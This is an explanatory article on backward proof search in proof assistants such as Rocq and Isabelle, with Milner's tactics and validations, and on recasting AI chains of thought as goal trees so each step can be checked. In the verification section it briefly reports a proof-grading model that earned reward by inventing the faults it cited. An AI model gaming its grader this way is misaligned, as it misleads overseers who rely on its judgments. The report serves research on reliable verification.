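# Backward proof search as a model for checking AI reasoning step by step

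## Proving a claim backwards, and what a chain of thought is

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Two of the best known are Rocq (formerly Coq), which French researchers began developing in the 1980s, and Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013. Rocq's change of name was completed with version 9.0, released on 12 March 2025, so most older books and papers use "Coq". According to the Rocq Prover's *Introduction and Contents*, mathematicians have used Rocq to check a proof of the four colour theorem, and programmers have used it to verify a C compiler. In both systems, the user usually starts from the theorem and works backwards, replacing it with smaller claims that would be enough to prove it, until nothing is left to prove.

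Backward proof search has become interesting outside mathematics because language models now write out reasoning before they answer, and people want to check that reasoning one step at a time.

### Rules that read in two directions

The rules behind proof assistants come largely from natural deduction, a kind of logical system that Gerhard Gentzen and Stanisław Jaśkowski described independently in 1934, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Deduction Systems in Logic* (2021). Gentzen complained that the logic of the day was far from how mathematicians argue. He set out to build a system "as close as possible to actual reasoning" (*Investigations into Logical Deduction*, the English translation of his paper, Gentzen 1969).

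Each rule links one or more premises to a conclusion. The rule for "and", written ∧, has the premises A and B and the conclusion A ∧ B, and it can be used in either direction. Someone working forwards who has proved both A and B can conclude A ∧ B. Someone working backwards starts with A ∧ B as the goal and sets out to prove A and B separately. An older Rocq Prover manual phrases the backward reading as "to prove this I have to prove this and this".

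When a rule is read backwards, proving the new claim is enough to prove the original one, but it may not be necessary. Take the rule for "or" (∨). Read forwards, a proof of either A or B is enough to prove A ∨ B. Read backwards, someone who wants to prove A ∨ B may choose to prove A, but could prove B instead. If A is false and B is true, the attempt to prove A will fail even though A ∨ B is true.

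Proving an "if…then" statement (A → B) uses a temporary assumption. Working forwards, we assume A, derive B, then drop the assumption and conclude A → B. Working backwards, we start with the goal A → B, add A to our assumptions, and try to prove B.

These rules introduce a connective in the conclusion, while others use a connective in a statement we already have. From A ∧ B, we can conclude A, and we can also conclude B. From A → B and A, we can conclude B. Read backwards, this means that if we want to prove B and already have A → B, we only need to prove A. If we have A ∨ B, we can prove C by proving it twice, once assuming A and once assuming B.

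One of Gentzen's examples uses most of these. It proves that if X ∨ (Y ∧ Z), then (X ∨ Y) ∧ (X ∨ Z). Suppose X ∨ (Y ∧ Z) holds. If X holds, then X ∨ Y and X ∨ Z both follow. If Y ∧ Z holds, Y gives X ∨ Y and Z gives X ∨ Z. Both cases give (X ∨ Y) ∧ (X ∨ Z), so the "if…then" statement is proved and no longer depends on any supposition.

### Goals, tactics and a short session in Rocq

Proof assistants have their own terms for proving a claim backwards. A goal is a claim to prove, together with the assumptions available for proving it. Those assumptions, and any facts already proved at that point, are the goal's context. A backward step replaces a goal with zero or more new goals, called subgoals, and a tactic is a command that performs such a step. The proof state is all the goals still open at a given moment, each with its context. Users often say "goal" for the claim alone, as the manual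 chapter on Coq's *proof mode* acknowledges, but the context can determine whether the claim is provable. An arbitrary claim B can't be proved without assumptions but is trivial to prove if B is one of them.

The match between tactics and natural deduction is close enough that Baelde (2018), in *Coq Tutorial*, could set out the basic tactics as inference rules, with the goal below a line and its subgoals above. The ones that matter for "and", "or" and "if…then" are these:

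| Tactic | Goal before | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| `split` | P ∧ Q | two subgoals, P and Q |
| `left`, `right` | P ∨ Q | P after `left`, Q after `right` |
| `intro H` | P → Q | Q, with P in the context under the name H |
| `apply H`, where H is P → Q | Q | P |
| `destruct H`, where H is P ∧ Q | any claim | the same claim, with P and Q as separate assumptions |
| `destruct H`, where H is P ∨ Q | any claim | the same claim twice, once assuming P and once assuming Q |
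| `exact H`, where H is P | P | nothing: the goal is proved |

Radboud University's *Introduction to Rocq*, a course file, contains a short proof that A ∧ B implies B ∧ A. The session here follows it with small changes of wording. Rocq's plain-text notation has `/\` for ∧ and `->` for →, and its display puts the context above a double line and the claim below. `Prop` is Rocq's word for the type of propositions. The user begins by stating the theorem:

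```
Lemma and_swap (A B : Prop) : A /\ B -> B /\ A.

1 goal
  A, B : Prop
  ============================
  A /\ B -> B /\ A
```

The claim is an "if…then", so the user moves its first half into the context. (`intros` is `intro` for as many assumptions as one likes.)

```
intros H.

1 goal
  A, B : Prop
  H : A /\ B
  ============================
  B /\ A
```

H is a single assumption with two facts inside it. `destruct` takes it apart and leaves the claim alone:

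```
destruct H as [HA HB].

1 goal
  A, B : Prop
  HA : A
  HB : B
  ============================
  B /\ A
```

Now the "and" rule, backwards. One goal becomes two, and Rocq prints the context only for the first:

```
split.

2 goals
  A, B : Prop
  HA : A
  HB : B
  ============================
  B

goal 2 is:
  A
```

The context already contains a proof of B, under the name HB:

```
exact HB.

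1 goal
  A, B : Prop
  HA : A
  HB : B
  ============================
  A
```

And it contains one of A:

```
exact HA.

No more goals.
```

If the user had typed `exact HA` while the claim was B, Rocq would have reported an error and left the proof state unchanged, because HA is a proof of A. The order of the commands is partly a matter of taste. If the user had run `split` before `destruct`, each subgoal would have had its own copy of H, and the user would have had to take H apart twice.

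The last command, `Qed`, closes the proof. Rocq builds a proof object as the commands run, and at `Qed` it passes the complete object to the kernel, a small trusted program that checks it against the stated theorem. A bug in a tactic therefore leads to an error message instead of a false theorem.

Few people argue backwards on paper. The current Rocq Prover manual describes forward reasoning as probably more common in human proofs, while Rocq's tactics mostly work backwards. Language models learned written reasoning from human text, and their solutions also tend to run forwards.

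### Chains of thought

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that a large enough model would produce such reasoning if its prompt contained a few worked examples. In one of their questions, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example in its prompt gave only a question and its answer. When the example also included the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. The technique raised accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, from 16% to 47%, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which describes it as standard practice since then. Developers now also train models to reason at length without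 examples in the prompt, typically by reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers.

A chain of thought is written as a sequence of sentences, whereas Gentzen's proofs, like the goals in a Rocq session, form a tree. Gentzen noticed the same difference between his proofs and human reasoning. People state one proposition after another and reuse a result as often as they like, but his trees allow each derived formula to be used only once. He thought the difference was convenient and inessential. Still, anyone who wants to check a model's chain the way Rocq checks a proof has to rearrange it into goals first.

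### Checking the answer and checking the steps

The easiest way to mark a model's solution is to compare its last line with a known answer and ignore the chain. Step checking, which researchers often call process verification, goes through the chain itself. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) describes a version that turns the solution into an ordered list of key claims, each small enough to check locally, and checks them in the order the reasoning used them. The order matters because later errors often follow from the first serious one.

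The standard for a whole solution is then strict. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), a solution with steps s₁, s₂, …, sₙ has the score

V(s₁) × V(s₂) × … × V(sₙ)

where V is 1 if the step contains no reasoning error, given the problem and the steps before it, and 0 if it contains one. A single bad step makes the whole product 0, whatever the answer.

Checking each step takes a lot of extra work and isn't always worth doing. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) separates final-answer error (how often the answer is wrong) from trace error (how often the reasoning is wrong). Training on answers alone achieves a low final-answer error with less human labelling, which is enough if only the answer matters. Feedback on the steps, or some approximation to it, helps when the reasoning also has to be right.

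The two error rates can differ because a right answer can rest on a wrong step. Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but the method is invalid. This example comes from *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), in which Mang, Chen and colleagues examined right answers with faulty reasoning from a small model that had been rewarded only for its answers. They sorted the faults into six kinds. The most common, with 34 of the 131 instances they list, was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x before ruling out x = 0. Another kind was the "miracle step", where the model struggles and then writes down the correct result without deriving it. When Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the miracle-step problems,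 compared with 63% for the other kinds. They suspect that the model had memorised some of the answers.

Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had led an early model to right answers on GSM8K, and found that only two had got there by coincidence. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a much higher rate on harder questions. It collected answers from a range of models to 2,500 science and engineering questions, and human annotators judged that 16.98% of all responses combined a correct answer with a flawed derivation. The share among correct answers alone must be at least that high. The two studies used different models and very different questions, so they can't show a trend, but they do suggest that sound reasoning on easy problems is poor evidence of sound reasoning on hard ones. Stronger models also reach right answers through flawed reasoning. On 32 questions where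 the small model's right answers had all been unsound, Mang and colleagues found flawed reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. They had picked those questions for being tricky, so the rates are poor evidence about ordinary use.

Sometimes the derivation is all there is to check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) points out that a request for a proof may have no final number in it, and that nobody has the solution to an open problem. Checking steps can also help where answers do exist. Wang and colleagues trained one model with a reward that required a sound derivation as well as a correct answer, and it scored 8.29 percentage points higher on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, than when it was rewarded for answers alone.

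In practice the step checker is often another language model, and it judges steps less accurately than final answers. On the solutions in PRIME, which Wang and colleagues had selected for being hard to judge, a specialised checking model called CompassVerifier-32B was right about the final answer 88.68% of the time and about the solution as a whole 73.29% of the time. The best model they tried reached 88.56% on the whole solution. While training a checker to grade proofs, Shao and colleagues found that it could earn its full reward by giving a bad proof the correct low mark but inventing the faults it cited. They had to train another model to check whether the faults were real.

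Nothing like that can happen when Rocq rejects `exact HA`, because anyone can see that the goal was B and HA proves A. A checker reading ordinary prose has no such fixed statement of what each step must establish, and "does this look right?" leaves much to the checker's judgment. Backward proof has a definite rule that the subgoals must be sufficient for the goal. Can that rule govern the checking of a chain of thought, and how much of its guarantee is lost when the goals are sentences in ordinary language instead of formulas?

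## What makes a backward step sound

A backward step is sound if solving the subgoals is enough to solve the goal. The computer scientist Robin Milner developed a precise version of this idea in the 1970s and set it out in a 1984 paper, *The use of machines to assist in rigorous proof*. The proof assistants Rocq, Isabelle and HOL all build on his work, according to Gordon's commentary *Tactics for mechanized reasoning* (2015).

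Milner's Stanford LCF (short for "logic of computable functions") let users prove theorems backwards, but only with a fixed set of commands, which they had to trust to split goals correctly. It also kept the whole proof in memory, on a computer with about 1 MB. To fix these problems, Milner built a successor at Edinburgh. Its tactics let users write their own commands and let the system discard a proof without losing the assurance that there had been one.

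### Goals, events and validations

Milner's theory also applies outside mathematics. It consists of goals and events, where an event is anything that can achieve a goal. In *Proof-Theoretic Semantics and Tactical Proof*, Gheorghiu and Pym (2023) retell his everyday example of people meeting. Two friends, Alice and Bob, want to meet before noon on Saturday. They replace this goal with two subgoals: Alice arrives under the clock at Waterloo Station before noon, and so does Bob.

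Suppose Bob arrives at 11:53 and Alice at 11:57. Both subgoals have been achieved, but if Bob sees nobody and leaves, they don't meet. The plan also needs a procedure for turning the arrivals into a meeting, namely that whoever arrives first waits. Milner called such a procedure a validation. It takes solutions of the subgoals and produces a solution of the original goal.

In Milner's theory, a tactic T produces the subgoals and the validation together. Applied to a goal G, it gives

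T(G) = (G₁, …, Gₙ; P)

where G₁ to Gₙ are the subgoals and P is the validation. A tactic may also fail, if the goal is of the wrong kind for it. T is valid if, whenever events E₁, …, Eₙ achieve G₁, …, Gₙ, the validation gives a result P(E₁, …, Eₙ) and that result achieves G.

Gheorghiu and Pym's example becomes invalid if we change "noon" to "evening" in the two subgoals but not in the goal. If Alice arrived at 3 p.m. and Bob at 4 p.m., both subgoals would be satisfied, but the two could not meet before noon.

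In LCF, a goal is a claim with its context, and the events that can achieve it are theorems. A theorem achieves a goal if it has the same claim and uses only assumptions from the goal's context. It need not use all of them, because extra assumptions never invalidate a proof in mathematics, though they can invalidate a conclusion in everyday reasoning.

The `split` tactic is valid. It reduces the goal "A and B" to the subgoals A and B, which both keep the original context. Its validation applies the "and" rule forwards, combining theorems A and B into a theorem that rests on the assumptions of both. Those assumptions all come from the original context, so the combined theorem achieves the goal.

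`intro` needs slightly more care because it adds A to the context. Solving its subgoal gives a theorem B that may depend on A. The validation removes A from the theorem's assumptions and concludes A → B. Any remaining assumptions were in the original context, so this theorem also achieves the goal.

### From valid steps to a finished proof

Validity is a property of single steps, but checking it at every step is enough for a finished proof. A tree of goals is finished if it is finite and every branch ends with a goal that some tactic solved without leaving subgoals. If every step in a finished tree is valid, then running the validations from the ends of the branches back to the root produces an event that achieves the root. The proof is by induction on the number of steps.

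If there is only one step, the tactic left no subgoals to achieve first. By the definition of validity, P, run on an empty list, therefore achieves the root.

Now suppose the tree has more steps, and that the result holds for all trees with fewer steps. The first step replaced the root G with subgoals G₁, …, Gₙ. Each subgoal is the root of a finished tree with fewer steps, so the validations in those trees produce events E₁, …, Eₙ that achieve G₁, …, Gₙ. Since the first step is valid, P(E₁, …, Eₙ) achieves G.

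Gordon works through a small case with four tactics. T₁ splits G into two subgoals. T₂ solves the first one outright, T₃ reduces the other to a single new subgoal, and T₄ solves that. The event that achieves G is then

P₁(P₂(), P₃(P₄()))

If the events are theorems, then P₂ and P₄ produce axioms, P₃ is a rule with one premise, and P₁ is a rule with two. Read from the inside out, the formula is an ordinary forward proof. Once early users of Edinburgh LCF had solved all the subgoals, they ran the validations by hand in the order P₂, P₄, P₃, P₁.

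The tree has to be finite. Suppose the goal is p and the only assumption is "if p, then p". Using that assumption backwards replaces the goal p with the subgoal p. The step is valid, since any proof of the subgoal is a proof of the goal, but we could repeat it forever without proving p. Gheorghiu and Pym (2024), in *Semantic Foundations of Reductive Reasoning*, use a similar example to show that a reduction can go on forever. Circular arguments in prose work the same way, so a checker that tests each step but not whether the branches end will accept them.

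### The proof state as a theorem

Milner's validations have a weakness because one piece of code produces the subgoals, another produces the validation, and nothing forces the two to match. Paulson (1990) points out in *Designing a Theorem Prover* that the user discovers a tactic is invalid only when the validation runs, after solving all the subgoals. The validation may then fail, run for ever or return something unwanted.

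HOL, a direct descendant of LCF, has a partial remedy. Its command `VALID` makes a tactic fail if its validation wouldn't produce a theorem that achieves the goal. A related command, `VALIDATE`, can repair some invalid steps. In one example from its documentation, the goal is q and the context contains p. The user offers a theorem that proves q from a different assumption, p′, and HOL rejects the step with the message "Invalid tactic". With `VALIDATE`, HOL accepts the same step but adds p′ as a new subgoal.

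Paulson's own proof assistant, Isabelle, does without validations altogether. Its proof state is itself a theorem, which we can write as

φ₁, …, φₙ ⇒ C

Here C is the main goal, φ₁ to φₙ are the subgoals still open, and the theorem is that the open subgoals imply the main goal. Paulson notes in *Isabelle: The Next 700 Theorem Provers* that the same formula can also be read as a rule of inference, with the subgoals as premises and the main goal as conclusion.

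At the start, the only subgoal is C, so the proof state is C ⇒ C, which is true whatever C is. A backward step takes one of the subgoals, φᵢ, and a known rule with conclusion φᵢ and premises ψ₁, …, ψₘ. The φs together imply C, and the ψs together imply φᵢ, so replacing φᵢ with the ψs gives a new list that still implies C. The new proof state is therefore also a theorem. If every step works like this, every state is a theorem, and when no subgoals are left, that theorem is C.

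*The Foundation of a Generic Theorem Prover* goes through a complete example. The main goal, which we can call T, is A ∧ B → (C → A ∧ C).

| Backward step | Subgoals still open |
|---|---|
| Start | T |
| Rule for "if…then" | C → A ∧ C, assuming A ∧ B |
| Rule for "if…then" | A ∧ C, assuming A ∧ B and C |
| Rule for "and" | A, and also C, each assuming A ∧ B and C |
| C is an assumption | A, assuming A ∧ B and C |
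| A follows from A ∧ B | A ∧ B, assuming A ∧ B and C |
| A ∧ B is an assumption | None |

For each row, Isabelle has a theorem that the subgoals in that row imply T. The last row has no subgoals, so its theorem is T.

In Isabelle, the theorem "A implies B" could represent either a finished proof of the goal "A implies B" or an unfinished proof of B with A still to be proved. *Theory Tactic*, a chapter of Isabelle's manual, explains that Isabelle therefore puts a marker around the main goal and removes it only when no subgoals are left.

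Someone who gives up halfway through an Isabelle proof still has a conditional theorem. With Milner's validations, they would have a list of open subgoals and some procedures that can't run yet.

### Sufficient but not necessary

Gheorghiu and Pym use the term "reductive logic" for the backward search for sufficient premises. It is more than deductive logic run in reverse because it also has to deal with attempts that never become proofs.

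The tactic `left` leads to such an attempt when it picks the false half of a true "or" statement. If it replaces "7 is even or 7 is odd" with "7 is even", Isabelle's proof state is the theorem "if 7 is even, then 7 is even or 7 is odd". The step is valid and the theorem is true, but it doesn't help because 7 is not even.

A failed branch therefore doesn't refute the goal by itself. A search can run out of subgoals, get stuck on one that no available step applies to, or go on forever. Only the first outcome settles whether the goal is true. Gheorghiu and Pym explain that the other two count against the goal only if a separate theorem shows that the search method would have found a proof if there were one.

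For some steps, refuting a subgoal also refutes the goal. A ∧ B is true exactly when A and B are both true, so after `split`, a counterexample to A is also a counterexample to the goal. Paulson (1996), in *Generic Automatic Proof Tools*, calls a rule safe if its premises are logically equivalent to its conclusion and each premise is in some sense smaller, so that the process ends. Isabelle's automatic prover applies safe rules whenever it can and leaves unsafe ones until last. `left` is unsafe. Using a "for all x" assumption once and then discarding it is also unsafe, because the proof may need the assumption again for a different x. *Beyond Theorem Proving* (2025) likewise requires that solving the subgoals solve the goal, and treats whether a provable goal always leads to provable subgoals as a separate question.

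A record of a search therefore needs two kinds of branching, and computer scientists call the result an AND-OR tree. When one step produces several subgoals, we have to solve them all, but when several steps are possible for the same goal, only one has to succeed. To refute a goal this way, we would have to show that every alternative fails and that none is missing. Ordinary arguments rarely list every alternative, so finding a false premise usually refutes the argument but not its conclusion.

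### Derivable or only provable

Subgoals can be "enough" for a goal in two senses. In the stronger sense, the goal is derivable from the subgoals, meaning that the rules of logic lead to it when the subgoals are taken as assumptions. Isabelle's proof states are theorems of this form, and *The Foundation of a Generic Theorem Prover* describes reducing a goal as deriving a new rule. In the weaker sense, the goal is only required to be provable whenever the subgoals are. Milner's definition uses the weaker sense, since a validation only has to work on events that can occur. Logicians call a rule admissible if it meets the weaker condition, and Gheorghiu and Pym note that in logic, a tactic is valid in Milner's sense exactly when it corresponds to an admissible rule.

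If a goal is derivable from its subgoals, it is also provable whenever they are, because we can attach proofs of the subgoals to the derivation. The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose A and B are unrelated claims that our axioms don't settle, and a tactic works only on the goal B with an empty context, which it replaces with A. A is not a theorem, so the subgoal can never be achieved. Milner's condition only covers what happens when the subgoals have been achieved, so the tactic counts as valid even though B doesn't follow from A.

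A more serious example is the cut rule, which lets us prove a lemma and then use it. Gentzen showed that in one of his systems, anything we can prove with this rule we can also prove without it. The rule is therefore admissible, even though it isn't derivable from the system's other rules.

The difference matters when someone adds an axiom. If we accept A as an axiom, A has a one-line proof but B still has none, so the tactic that replaced B with A is no longer valid. A step in which the goal is derivable from the subgoals stays valid, because the derivation doesn't depend on which other claims have proofs.

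Derivability is the better standard for a chain of thought. The leaf claims, at the ends of its branches, may include a measurement or a witness statement, which we accept on evidence rather than prove by logic. Each claim accepted this way acts like a new axiom. A step that was acceptable only because nobody could prove its premise stops being acceptable once someone accepts that premise.

### What a faulty tactic can and can't do

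Suppose a programmer writes a bad version of `split` that replaces the goal A ∧ B with only A. A user applies it and proves A. The validation must then return the theorem A ∧ B, given only the theorem A.

In LCF, a faulty tactic can waste the user's time but can't prove anything false. Users write tactics in ML, a programming language that Milner's group designed for the purpose. A goal and a theorem both consist of a list of assumptions and a claim, but ML treats theorems as a separate type of data, and only the functions for LCF's axioms and inference rules can create them. A tactic therefore can't relabel a goal as a theorem. Suppose a tactic reduces the goal "A and B" to A alone. Its validation, the function meant to build a theorem for the original goal from theorems for the subgoals, then has a theorem for A but not the one for B that the "and" rule also needs. The validation can stop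 with an error or return some other genuine theorem, perhaps A itself.

In LCF, only the inference rules can make a theorem. Milner thought this was of "great pragmatic significance", because it meant he could let people write whatever tactics they liked, including invalid ones. It also let LCF save memory, because every theorem must have had a proof, so there was no need to keep the proof itself.

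Rocq's developers adapted Milner's idea so that the system keeps the proof as an object, which the kernel checks at `Qed`. Lean works in a similar way. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022), which describes an AI prover for Lean and another system, reports that Lean's tactics sometimes generate incorrect proofs. The prover therefore calls the kernel after every tactic instead of waiting until the end.

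This protection makes algorithms harder to program and sometimes slow, because under Milner's approach even a very clever algorithm has to derive its results through the basic rules. Another proof assistant, PVS, relied on powerful built-in algorithms instead, and proving theorems with it took less human effort. Gordon wrote in 2015 that people had been debating for at least 20 years whether the extra assurance was worth the loss of speed. The assurance also depends on the kernel being correct, and people have found bugs in kernels.

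With a kernel in place, soundness doesn't depend on who or what suggests the next step. Gheorghiu and Pym quote a slogan from earlier work by Pym and Eike Ritter, "Proof-search = Reductive Logic + Control". Control covers which subgoal to work on, which tactic to try and when to backtrack. With poor control, a search can miss a proof or run forever, but it can't produce a false theorem.

This makes control a suitable job for a language model. In *Lean Copilot* (2024), a model suggests tactics for the current goal, and a search program called Aesop tries them and backtracks when they fail to lead to a proof. On its own, Aesop chooses from the same set of rules for every goal in a search. If the model suggests nonsense, the search takes longer. A suggestion succeeds only if it leads to a proof that the kernel accepts, however confident or well written it is.

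### Subgoals that share an unknown

The induction proof assumed that each subgoal is a definite claim that can be solved without looking at the others, which isn't always true. Suppose the goal is "someone had a key and was in the building". We may not know yet who it was, so we write ?x for the person and split the goal into "?x had a key" and "?x was in the building".

One investigator finds out that Alice had a key, and another finds out that Bob was in the building. Each has solved a subgoal, but the goal is still open, because Alice may have been at home and Bob may not have had a key. The validation requires that the same person had a key and was in the building.

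Milner's original system didn't allow unknowns in goals. The user had to name the person before splitting the goal, which is safe but requires knowing the answer in advance. Isabelle allows unknowns, and it can treat them consistently because its proof state is a single theorem. After the split, the state is "if ?x had a key and ?x was in the building, then someone had a key and was in the building", which is true for every ?x. When we solve the first subgoal with Alice, Isabelle replaces ?x with Alice everywhere, and the state becomes "if Alice was in the building, then someone had a key and was in the building".

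This is still a true theorem, but it may be a dead end. Perhaps Carol had a key and was in the building, while Alice was at home all day. Then the goal is true, but choosing Alice has made the remaining subgoal false, and we have to go back and try Carol. As Paulson warns, when subgoals share unknowns, solving one can make another impossible to solve. A step that fills in no unknowns can't cause this problem.

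A different mistake with unknowns would prove something false if the system allowed it. Everything is equal to itself, but it doesn't follow that there is one thing to which everything is equal. To try to prove that there is, working backwards, we write ?y for the one thing and take an arbitrary object b, so that the subgoal is b = ?y. Setting ?y to b would turn the subgoal into b = b and finish the proof. But ?y has to be the same for every object, so we can't choose it to suit b. Folderol, a small prover that Paulson wrote for teaching, records which unknowns were already in the goal when b was introduced and doesn't let b replace any of them. The same mistake in prose would be "every customer had a complaint, so there is a complaint that every customer had".

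Builders of AI provers also have to deal with unknowns shared between subgoals. *LeanTree* (2025) and *NanoProof* (2026), which both describe tools for proof search in Lean, use the example of proving 2 ≤ 5 through an intermediate number ?m. The subgoals are 2 ≤ ?m and ?m ≤ 5. Setting ?m to 7 solves the first, but the second becomes 7 ≤ 5, which is false. If we set ?m to 2 instead, the second becomes 2 ≤ 5, which is the original goal.

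Search is faster when a program can work on subgoals separately, so LeanTree splits a proof state into individual goals but keeps goals that share unknowns together. *Nazrin* (2026) points out that because of these links, the search is no longer a simple tree. *Pantograph* (2024), an interface between Lean and other programs, treats the choice of a number in the number example as a third goal, alongside the two inequalities. Once the user has chosen 3, the inequalities become 2 ≤ 3 and 3 ≤ 5, which can be proved separately. The same approach works for the key. If we name Carol first, one investigator can check whether she had a key and another can check whether she was in the building.

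## Recasting a chain of thought as a tree of goals

Milner's paper opens with the example of friends meeting and then turns to logic. Gordon thinks the word "event" may come from that example, in which a goal was achieved by somebody being in a certain place at a certain time.

Gheorghiu and Pym take the example of the friends and the station clock further. If Bob is travelling from Birmingham, the subgoal that he arrives before noon divides into smaller ones. One is that he takes the Underground from Euston to Waterloo, which he can achieve by catching the 11:46 southbound train. We can therefore build a tree of goals from ordinary sentences. To build one from a chain of thought, we first have to decide what each part of the theory stands for.

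| Milner's term | The two friends | LCF | A written chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Alice and Bob meet before noon | A claim with its assumptions | A claim the model has to establish, with everything it may use at that point |
| Event | Their meeting at 11:57 | A theorem | Whatever settles the claim: a proof, a calculation, a document, a measurement |
| Achievement | The meeting was in time | The theorem has the right claim and no extra assumptions | The evidence is good enough for the claim |
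| Validation | Whoever arrives first waits | A rule of inference, run forwards | The reason why the subgoals are together enough |

The last column is looser than the others. In LCF, a program can test whether a theorem achieves a goal, but with a chain of thought, somebody has to decide what is good enough to achieve it. Everyone will accept a calculation for 23 − 20 = 3, but for "the ship left on Wednesday" one person may want the port's log and another may accept an email.

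Written chains also tend to leave out the validation. A model may write "they will both be at the station by noon, so they will meet" without mentioning that the first to arrive has to wait. Anyone checking the step has to write out the missing part as a statement that is either true or false, called the step's obligation.

### From sentences to goals

The conversion splits the text into single moves, records the context and the goal before and after each one, names the kind of move, and states its obligation. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this to find errors in mathematical proofs written by language models. Another language model does most of the converting, following detailed written instructions.

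Splitting comes first because one sentence in a proof often does several things, such as substituting a value, drawing a conclusion and changing what remains to be shown. A checker may approve the sentence after looking at only one of these. FaithSieve instructs the model to put one inference in each piece and to correct nothing, leaving wrong equations as they are and keeping words such as "only", "all" and "unique". If the model tidies up an error while splitting, no later check can find it. This does happen. Two experts compared 50 proofs with their split versions and concluded that the first error had survived intact in 43.

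Each node of the tree is a goal, which as before consists of a context Γ and a claim G. One solution in FaithSieve's records starts from f(0) = 6 and f(2x + 3) = 2f(x) + 3 for every x, and derives f(3) = 15 and then f(9) = 33. If the question was to find f(9), the root of the tree has to come from the end of the chain, because the claim f(9) = 33 was not known at the start.

| Move | Context before | Claim before | Claim after | Obligation |
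|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put x = 0, so f(3) = 2 × 6 + 3 = 15 | The equation for f; f(0) = 6 | f(9) = 33 | f(9) = 33 | The context implies f(3) = 15 |
| Put x = 3, so f(9) = 2 × 15 + 3 = 33 | The same, and f(3) = 15 | f(9) = 33 | None: the goal is proved | The context implies f(9) = 33 |

The first move runs forwards: it adds a fact to the context and leaves the claim alone. It still fits into a backward tree, because we can read any forward move as a reduction. Someone who has the goal (Γ, G) and derives a new fact h has replaced that goal with two subgoals:

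(Γ, h) and (Γ ∪ {h}, G)

Introducing an intermediate claim h splits the goal into two subgoals. The first is to prove h, and the second is to prove the original claim with h available. This is the cut rule read backwards, and Rocq's tactic for it is `assert`. Proving both subgoals proves the original claim whatever h is, so all the risk is in the first, which requires showing that the existing assumptions Γ imply h.

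A purely forward chain therefore becomes a tree with a long trunk and a short side branch at every step. In Gentzen's trees, each derived formula could be used only once, but here h stays in the context, and later moves can use it any number of times.

Recording the context matters most when a chain considers cases. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a puzzle about who lives in which house. A small model split the problem into two cases at step 66, and at step 90 it made a deduction that contradicted the assumption of the case it was working on. A process reward model, which is trained to score single steps, missed the error at step 90 and flagged step 112, where the small model had correctly given up the case.

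### What each kind of move has to satisfy

FaithSieve writes obligations from templates, one for each kind of move, so that the model doing the conversion doesn't have to summarise the proof in its own words. Five kinds cover most of what happens in a proof:

| Kind of move | What changes | Obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Derived fact | A new fact h joins the context | The context implies h |
| Rewrite | One expression replaces another | The two are equal, or equivalent, given the context |
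| Goal reduction | The claim G becomes G′ | The context and G′ together imply G |
| Case split | The goal becomes several, each with one case added to its context | The context implies that at least one of the cases holds |
| Witness | "Some object has property P" becomes "this object has property P" | This object has property P |

A case split can miss a case. "m is odd" and "m is even" cover every whole number, but "m is prime" and "m is even" leave out 9. Reducing an existence claim to a witness is always sound, because one example is enough to prove that something exists, but the example itself may be wrong. In one proof from FaithSieve's records, the goal was to write X² + 7 as a sum of four squares of polynomials, and the polynomials proposed were X² + 2, −1, −1 and −1. At X = 1, X² + 7 is 8, but the sum of the squares is 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12. This witness fails, although four other polynomials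 might still work.

Goal reductions are the easiest to get wrong without noticing. Suppose a problem gives 2x² = 18, and a model that wants to prove x = 3 writes "to show x = 3 it suffices to show x² = 9". It then divides the given equation by 2 and declares the proof finished. The subgoal x² = 9 is true and follows from the context in one line. The obligation is a different statement:

if 2x² = 18 and x² = 9, then x = 3

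This is false, because x could be −3. A checker that tested only whether each equation was correct would approve 2x² = 18 and x² = 9 and miss the mistake, which is in the word "suffices".

The same sentence is correct if x is the length of a side, because the context then contains x > 0, which rules out −3. The model might also introduce that fact itself, by writing "since x is positive, it suffices to show x² = 9". This step both adds a fact and changes the claim, so FaithSieve gives it two obligations. The context must imply x > 0, and x > 0 and x² = 9 must together imply x = 3. If we checked only the second, we would be assuming x > 0 without having shown it, and the faulty proof would pass.

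An obligation can also be true for reasons unrelated to the writer's argument. Suppose the context contains x³ = 27. Then x = 3 follows from that alone, so "the context and x² = 9 imply x = 3" is true, and a theorem prover will correctly approve the step. But if the writer believed that a number is determined by its square, the approval hides a mistake that the writer may repeat in the next problem.

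Wang and colleagues describe a related problem with large steps. If someone argues from a to b and then from b to c, proving that a implies c doesn't check either step. Smaller steps give a prover fewer ways to bypass an error, though the x³ example shows that it can still happen.

### A shipment to Oslo

Nothing in the procedure depends on equations. Suppose a model writes: "The shipment leaves Rotterdam by Wednesday and the crossing takes at most two days, so it will reach Oslo by Friday." As a tree, this is one reduction with two subgoals:

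```
The shipment reaches Oslo by Friday
├── It leaves Rotterdam by Wednesday
└── The crossing takes at most two days
```

The obligation is to show that if the shipment leaves Rotterdam by Wednesday and the crossing takes at most two days, it reaches Oslo by Friday. This holds because two days after Wednesday is Friday. If the first subgoal were "it leaves by Thursday", both subgoals could be true and the shipment could still arrive on Saturday.

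Both subgoals are leaf claims. The evidence might be a port log for the departure and the carrier's records for the crossing. The tree separates three checks that the original sentence combined. Someone at the port can check the first claim, someone at the carrier can check the second, and anyone with a calendar can check the sum. As in the example of the key, the two leaf checks share an unknown, in this case the ship. The crossing time has to be for the ship that carried this shipment, so the fastest ferry's time doesn't help if the goods are on a slow freighter.

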